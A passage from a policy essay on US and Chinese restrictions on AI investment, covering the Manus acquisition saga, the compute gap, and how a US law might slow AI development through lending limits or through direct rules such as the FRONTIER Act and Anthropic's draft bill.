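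Part 850 had been in force for only a few months, and Benchmark did not report the investment. After other Silicon Valley investors publicly criticized the deal, Treasury wrote to ask whether the rules covered it. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) describes two arguments that Benchmark's lawyers had given the firm.

The lawyers called Manus a "wrapper", a company that builds a product on other companies' models. On this view, Manus did not develop AI, because it relied on models from Anthropic, Alibaba and others and only fine-tuned some of them. The lawyers also thought Manus wasn't Chinese for legal purposes, because its parent was registered in the Cayman Islands and its staff worked in the United States, Singapore and Japan as well as China.

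Neither argument was certain to succeed. Part 850 exempts fine-tuning for a company's internal use, but Manus was selling its product, so that argument would depend largely on how much it had changed the models. A Cayman registration doesn't help if a company's headquarters are in Beijing or if Chinese citizens own half of it. Treasury has not announced a penalty against Benchmark. Treasury's review began before Manus moved to Singapore, and Rhodium Group thinks Treasury struggled to justify it.

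Manus moved its headquarters that summer and laid off staff in China. According to Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS*, supporters considered the move sensible for a company with customers abroad, while critics pointed to political risk and pressure from investors. If the American rules contributed to the decision, they did not slow Manus much. It kept selling its agent from Singapore, and by December its annualized revenue exceeded $100 million.

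On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that Meta was buying it, in a deal worth more than $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. The purchase therefore resembled the buyouts that Part 850 exempts because they end Chinese ownership of technology.

Beijing objected for the same reason. In January its commerce ministry said it would check whether the sale complied with Chinese law on technology exports and overseas investment. By March the *Financial Times* had reported that two Manus executives could not leave China, according to Caixin's *Meta’s Manus Deal Faces Scrutiny in China Over Tech Exports, Antitrust Concerns* (2026).

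On 27 April 2026 China's top planning agency prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus in a one-line statement that gave no reasons, and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. Meta replied that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Beijing used its security review of foreign investment rather than the export controls many lawyers had expected, and applied the review to a company that had already moved abroad.

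Undoing the sale took months:

- In June, early investors including HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).
- In July, Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder, as Dina (2026), in *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder*, reported.
- In August, Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since the day of the sale, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).
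- By early September it was independent again under its founders, TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports.
- On 8 October it announced that it had raised more than $500 million from Boyu Capital, IDG Capital, Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

The last round was more than six times the size of Benchmark's. Chinese-linked investors could easily replace an American fund's money, at least for a startup that was already famous. The case is weaker evidence about an unknown startup seeking its first few million dollars, and it doesn't show whether Boyu's advice is as good as Benchmark's.

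### China's own limits on American money

Three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg reported that Beijing planned to require approval for American investment in leading Chinese AI companies. According to The Next Web, the aim is to stop American investors from bringing expertise and contacts to these companies without state oversight. Biden had wanted to keep the same expertise and contacts from them.

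Beijing is also tightening control over what leaves the country. Rules in force since 1 June 2026 allow security reviews of Chinese companies' overseas investments and technology transfers. They also cover sending experts abroad or training people there, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). A startup that wants to follow Manus to Singapore may now need permission to transfer its engineers' knowledge there.

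For decades China had encouraged its most ambitious companies to seek American capital. Startmag's *Not just Manus* warns that the shift away from this policy could isolate the country's technology industry from investors who supported it for twenty years. The Manus order may deter Americans even from investments that both governments allow, because venture funds make money by selling their stakes. A fund will pay less for a startup it may never be able to sell to an American company.

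All this makes the effect of the American program harder to isolate after April 2026. Suppose Americans would make 40 investments a year in Chinese AI if neither government interfered. The American rules would block 25 of them and China's rules would block 20, including 15 that the American rules also block, so 10 would go ahead.

The American program seems responsible for 25 of the 30 lost deals. But if Washington abolished it, only 10 would come back, because Beijing would still block the other 15. Both numbers are correct, but only the first includes deals that both governments would block. A researcher who sees only the 10 deals that weren't lost can't work out either number.

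### Is China short of money or chips?

Extra money speeds up an AI developer only if it can buy what the developer lacks. For large models, this is mostly computing power, and American export controls restrict China's supply of the best chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

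China has abundant electricity, and Epoch AI does not attribute the gap to a shortage of it. Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. A venture fund can't change that by investing in a startup that trains models. If China can get only a fixed number of advanced chips, a startup that uses new American money to get some of them leaves fewer for other Chinese companies, and the country's total stays the same.

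The investment figures also suggest that Chinese investors have money to spare. In 2025 they put $17.2 billion into AI companies around the world, while Chinese AI companies raised only $13.9 billion from all sources, according to the OECD. Chinese investors apparently found better or safer investments abroad for some of their money.

American AI companies raised $194 billion that year, 14 times as much as Chinese ones. Capital Group estimates capital spending by large American technology firms at 7.5 times that of their Chinese counterparts in 2025 and 6.7 times in 2026. These gaps could reflect a shortage of capital in China or a shortage of chips, since a company that cannot buy the chips it wants will also spend less.

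Money matters more for smaller developers. Before Ji Yichao became known as Manus's chief scientist, he built a series of open models that tried to reproduce OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons step by step. He published the work unfinished, explaining that he lacked the time and money to complete it. His experiments had used the equivalent of dozens of Nvidia H100 chips, which a small investment could easily have paid for.

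Investment in chipmakers could eventually relieve the shortage itself. Tng and George found that venture investment in Chinese AI chips doubled from $0.8 billion in 2024 to $1.6 billion in 2025, with state funds and large companies playing an unusually big part. The Outbound program covers these companies too. If American money and expertise would have helped one of them make better chips, withholding that help might slow Chinese AI more than any ban on investing in model developers, though the effect would take years to show.

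### Does slowing Chinese developers slow AI?

Even if the program slowed Chinese developers, it might not slow AI as a whole. The program was never meant to do that, but the distinction matters to anyone who sees investment limits as a way to slow the technology.

An American fund that can't invest in an AI company in Hangzhou may well invest the money in one in San Francisco. Talented people can move too. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, when asked about Benchmark's investment at a Senate hearing, argued that the United States should keep attracting the world's best people and that money would be available to back them. If money and talent do move to the United States, the program changes where people develop AI and who controls it, while the total effort stays about the same or grows.

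The sums are small in any case. Chinese companies received about 5 percent of the world's venture investment in AI in 2025, and deals that included a foreign investor made up a small fraction of that. Without those deals, the global total would have been about 0.3 percent lower, assuming none of the money went to AI elsewhere.

Pressure can also make researchers more inventive. Bill Gurley, a partner at Benchmark, predicted that American limits on chip sales would "enhance & accelerate" Chinese innovation. He was discussing chips, not investment, and his firm had a stake in the argument. But Semafor accepts that scarcity pushed Chinese researchers to find more efficient ways to train and run models, and American startups widely use DeepSeek's open models. Methods that Chinese labs invent to save chips can soon help American labs use their own chips more efficiently.

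The argument that slowing China would slow AI overall depends mainly on competition. American developers often justify their speed by pointing to Chinese rivals. If those rivals fell far behind, American companies would have less reason to rush, and politicians might more readily accept delays for safety. Fewer strong Chinese laboratories would also mean fewer people working on the hardest problems and fewer open models for others to build on.

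Semafor argues for nearly the opposite response, in which the United States slows China as much as possible and also does everything it can to speed up at home. A government that followed this advice would treat a Chinese delay as a chance to extend its lead. American companies also compete with one another, so a weaker Chinese rival would give them little reason to wait.

Money and talent seem more likely to move than to disappear, at least while investors are eager to fund AI elsewhere. Reduced competition could cause a larger slowdown, but only if Chinese developers fell much further behind than the loss of some American venture capital could plausibly cause.

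## What would a law to slow AI through finance have to settle?

The COINS Act lets Treasury restrict American investment in AI developers in countries of concern, but not in a developer in California. If Congress wanted to slow AI at home by limiting developers' funding, it would have to pass another law.

Removing the words "country of concern" from the COINS Act would not be enough, because the act leaves out ordinary bank loans and publicly traded shares, two of the main ways a large American company raises money.

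### The choices Congress would face

The COINS Act still works as a checklist, because its drafters had to answer most of the same questions.

| Choice | The COINS Act's answer | What a domestic law would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | National security and foreign policy | Whether to prevent disasters, gain time for safety research or soften AI's economic effects |
| Agency | Treasury | A bank regulator, the Department of Commerce or a new body |
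| Trigger | A deal with a company that has the specified foreign ties and works on a listed technology | The size of a cluster, a planned training run or the developer's spending |
| Instruments | Private shares, convertible notes, joint ventures and loans that resemble ownership | Whether to add ordinary loans, bonds, leases and public share sales |
| Exemptions | Small deals, public securities and deals in the national interest | Which borrowers and uses to spare, including the government's own projects |
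| Evidence | General rules, with no finding about each deal | A general cap or a finding about each project |
| Review | Court challenges, annual reports and testimony to Congress | How quickly a borrower can appeal |
| End date | December 2032 | A fixed date or a condition that lifts the limit |

The law's purpose affects most of the other choices. If Congress mainly feared biological weapons, it could restrict only clusters for training the most capable models. If it feared mass unemployment, it might also restrict data centers that only run existing models for customers, since the models running there would replace workers.

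It is harder to decide which loans a law should cover than which models. A company borrows to build a cluster before anyone trains a model on it, so there is no training compute to measure. Congress could use the cluster's planned computing capacity instead, as one commenter suggested to Treasury in 2024. But capacity wouldn't show how the cluster will be used, since the same chips can train a dangerous model, run a chatbot or forecast the weather.

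The law would also have to define whose borrowing counts. A developer can lease a cluster from a separate company that borrows to pay for it. A limit on borrowing by AI developers wouldn't cover that loan, and neither would an ownership test like the one in Part 850 if neither company owned the other.

A general cap on clusters above a certain size would be quick to apply and would leave officials little room for favoritism, but it would also block clusters meant for weather forecasting. Requiring officials to make a finding about each project would avoid that, but they would have to predict how a developer will use a cluster that hasn't been built.

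### Who would decide on a $10 billion loan?

Suppose an American developer wants a training cluster that costs $10 billion. A separate company will own it, borrow the full amount from ten banks at 7 percent interest and lease the cluster to the developer.

If each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the building and the network, the loan pays for 250,000 chips. Assume that each can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 percent of full speed:

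250,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 10^20 operations a second

The cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. The loan decision therefore comes long before the training, which may take only a few weeks.

#### A bank regulator with a wider mandate

Congress could tell bank regulators to consider the dangers of AI models when they set capital requirements. The OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve would then decide how much capital the ten banks needed for the loan. On the assumptions used earlier, raising the risk weight from 100 to 250 percent would increase the interest rate by about 1.5 percentage points, or $150 million a year. A developer that expected the cluster to earn $4 billion a year would probably pay the extra interest.

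Bank examiners know how to judge whether a tenant can pay its rent, but they would need another agency or outside experts to tell them whether a model could help someone make a virus.

Their two goals could also conflict. A developer with highly capable models may have many customers and so be very likely to repay its loans. The abilities that worry the regulator would then make lending to it safer for the banks. Congress would have to say which goal comes first, or each regulator would decide for itself.

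The banks could challenge the new capital rule in court. The developer would have a harder time suing, but it might not need to, because a private credit fund could make the loan instead, much as nonbanks took over leveraged lending after 2013.

#### An AI authority with power over funding

Congress could instead create an AI authority and require its approval for any financing above $1 billion for a large cluster. The cluster's owner would apply before borrowing, and the authority might have 60 days to answer. This would resemble CFIUS's case-by-case review more than the Outbound program.

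The authority could bind the borrower as well as the lenders. An American company that needs permission to borrow would need it whether the money came from New York or Abu Dhabi, so it couldn't avoid the requirement by changing lenders. This is a large advantage over a rule that applies only to banks.

The authority could ask for the developer's training plans, details of its safeguards and independent tests of its earlier models. The authority's staff would presumably understand this evidence better than bank examiners do. It would still be a poor guide to what the developer later does, because construction might take two years and the developer could change its plans several times before the first training run.

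The authority could no longer refuse a loan once the owner had spent the money. But it could attach conditions that lasted as long as the loan, such as a ban on training above a certain size without further tests. It would then be regulating training, but only for companies that had borrowed.

The owner, the developer and the banks should all be able to appeal, first at a hearing and then in court. Appeals would need to be quick because banks don't keep loan offers open indefinitely. If an appeal took a year, the owner could lose the project even after winning the case.

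#### Rules for training, with finance left alone

The FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill before Congress, would regulate AI directly and would not require anyone to approve the $10 billion loan. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

A developer's duties under the bill would depend on its size and on what it trained. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that trains such a model and is in the bill's top tier by revenue and AI spending would have to hire a licensed independent organization to assess its safety measures continually.

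Suppose those assessors conclude that the new model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping human control. The case would then go through these steps:

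- The assessors have 72 hours to refer the case to the secretary of commerce.
- The secretary may issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model for up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first.
- A final order requires a written finding of imminent risk. It expires after 90 days unless the secretary makes a fresh finding.
- The developer can demand a fast hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and the appeals court above it.
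- Congress receives a copy of every order.

The banks have no part in this procedure, but they would have reason to follow it. Interest on the loan for 90 days is about $173 million. The developer could still use the cluster for other work during a suspension. Ignoring the order would cost more, because the maximum civil penalty of $10 million a day is over five times the daily interest.

Banks that foresaw this might ask about the developer's safeguards before lending, or write safety conditions into the loan contract. A rule about training could therefore make lenders more careful without giving a financial regulator any new power.

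### Do current proposals use finance?

None of the main American proposals uses limits on lending or investment to slow AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. He rejects a complete pause. He favors coordinating with China on safety while continuing export controls.

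Amodei's proposed speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. He also wants the government to be able to block the training or release of a model that presents an unacceptable risk, according to passages quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk on roughly the scale used in the FRONTIER Act (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The Department of Commerce would first have to persuade a federal court. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department, according to Hashim's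 *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

| Choice | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to block a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of similar harm | Unacceptable risk to the public |
| Who decides | Secretary of commerce | A federal court, at Commerce's request | The government |
| What it can block | Development, release and internal use | Release or use | Training, release and internal use |
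| Evidence | A written finding | A detailed case put to the court | A "well-defined administrative process" |
| Limit on loans or investment | None | None reported | None |

In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The request concerned control over the research, not limits on who may lend to the companies doing it.

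Another bipartisan bill would also regulate AI directly. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses financial thresholds only to determine which duties a company has. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The top tier starts above $5 billion in revenue, with at least $10 billion in spending. The bill also excludes a fall in the value of shares from property damage, so a stock market crash would not count as a catastrophe.

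Under the revenue test, a secretive laboratory with $15 billion from investors and no product to sell would not count as "large", however powerful its models. It would still have to report serious incidents and obey emergency orders, but it would not have to publish a safety framework or undergo an annual audit.

The FRONTIER Act could make it harder to restrain AI through finance. Its emergency power would be the "exclusive means" for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If a bank regulator blocked the $10 billion loan for that reason, the developer could argue that the regulator had bypassed the Act's procedure. The regulator might answer that she had restricted a loan rather than a model. If Congress wanted both the FRONTIER Act and financial restraints on AI, it would need to settle this question in the text.

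The bill would stop states from adding their own requirements on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. But it probably would not stop a state from telling its pension fund to sell its shares in AI developers.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The leading companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House that month.

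### Would these rules protect the largest companies?

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. He argued that compliance has "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that makers of small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

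The arithmetic supports his claim if every company faces the same rules. Audits and staff that cost $20 million a year would equal 0.4 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, and 40 percent for one that takes in $50 million.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors try to avoid this by placing the heaviest duties on the biggest companies. Representative Scott Franklin said the bill covers only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Anthropic's draft has a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, and Sacks warned that it would eventually cover much smaller startups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

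Exempting small developers would address Sacks's objection but worry safety advocates, who point out that people can download smaller models and remove their safeguards. A law can't fully satisfy both. A threshold that rises as the most advanced models improve would exempt most startups, but it would also exempt some dangerous models.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had long supported regulation even though critics accused it of regulatory capture. Anthropic's own plans would also slow the company down, at least a little. That doesn't refute the accusation, because a market leader that slows down can still gain if its rivals slow down more. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts much of Amodei's case for slowing down but does not trust the industry to police itself.

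Safety critics say Anthropic is seeking rules that are too weak. Hashim objects that evaluators could certify themselves under its draft bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic promised after the backlash to revise the draft's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

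Sacks's objection would be stronger against a law that restricted finance, because expensive credit hurts only companies that need to borrow. Karpf notes that Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row by September, and *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that its shares now trade publicly. Anthropic can therefore pay for some computing from its income and sell shares to pay for more. A new rival with no income would face the full effect of a limit on loans.

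### What would authorization settle?

A clear statute would settle whether an agency may restrict AI funding and for what purpose. The bank supervisor who feared biological weapons could cite that fear in her order, and a court would have less reason to ask whether her concern about defaults was sincere. A developer would also find it harder to argue that she had claimed a major power without permission from Congress.

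An official with power to stop dangerous projects could still use safety as a pretext to act against a company that had criticized the president. Hashim thinks fear of an unpredictable government explains why Anthropic wants a court to approve each order. Strict court review protects companies from abuse but makes a truly dangerous model harder to stop, so Congress would have to decide how much of each risk to accept.

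### What would remain unsettled?

A threshold set by Congress isn't necessarily a good measure of danger. The FRONTIER Act improves on Part 850 by clearly counting the computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. However, the Commerce official who runs the program could only raise the threshold of 10^26 operations, not lower it, even though the bill directs that official to consider improvements in efficiency, which are a reason to lower it. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

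A law that applied to American borrowers would stop them from switching to a foreign lender, but a developer could still rent a cluster abroad from a foreign owner. Congress could restrict those leases too, and would then need a way to find out what computing Americans rent abroad.

Companies that fund themselves are a bigger problem. Capital Group's estimates imply that large American technology firms will spend about $790 billion on capital investments in 2026, or $10 billion in less than five days. Not all of that money goes to AI, but a company of this size could build the example's cluster without any help from a bank.

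Even a law passed by Congress could be challenged under the Constitution. A developer might claim that a limit on training restricts its freedom of speech, and a lender might demand compensation if the government canceled a loan the lender had already made. Both might complain of unfair treatment if they had no chance to respond. Congress could reduce the last two risks by covering only new loans and guaranteeing a prompt hearing. The speech claim would remain, and it isn't clear how courts would rule on it.

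Finally, an agency can choose not to use a power. The FRONTIER Act allows but does not require the secretary of commerce to suspend a model. In September 2026 Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", as Lau and colleagues note, weeks before signing the accord with the companies. A secretary who also thought the warnings were a hoax might never find a risk imminent.

An agency also needs enough staff to use its powers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the duties the bill would give a small new office, including licensing assessors, reviewing incident reports, revising thresholds and advising on emergency orders. The COINS Act authorized spending and granted special hiring powers for a narrower job. An agency that also reviewed loans would need bankers as well as AI specialists.

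### Direct rules or financial ones?

If the danger comes from training or using a model, a rule about training or use is usually better than one about financing. It applies whether the developer borrowed the money, sold shares or used its profits. It can also restrict the developer until it adopts a specific safeguard. A higher interest rate only makes the project more expensive, and the developer may save money by cutting its safety team.

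Even direct rules may cause only short delays. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The group also estimates that Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by six weeks postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

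These estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that holding up one loan for a few weeks would achieve little, because researchers would keep using the chips they already had. A lasting limit on the total computing power a company uses for AI research, which Lifland prefers, would be harder to avoid.

Financing rules could still be a useful supplement, mainly because lenders learn about a project early. Congress could require them to report any financing above $1 billion for an AI cluster, much as investors report notifiable deals to Treasury. The government would then know who was likely to have a large cluster in two years, including laboratories with no revenue and cloud companies that never train a model. Reporting would not stop anyone from building, so a poorly chosen trigger would do less harm than it would in a ban. The largest companies could avoid reporting by paying for clusters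 themselves, unless the law made them report those too.

Debt can also make a later safety order harder to issue. If the developer owes rent on a $10 billion cluster, its landlord and ten banks have a reason to oppose any suspension. Officials may hesitate to stop a model if doing so could also bankrupt its developer. Less borrowing at the start would reduce that pressure. Bank supervisors could help without a new mandate by asking lenders whether each borrower could keep paying through a 90-day suspension, because supervisors already monitor the risk that borrowers can't pay.
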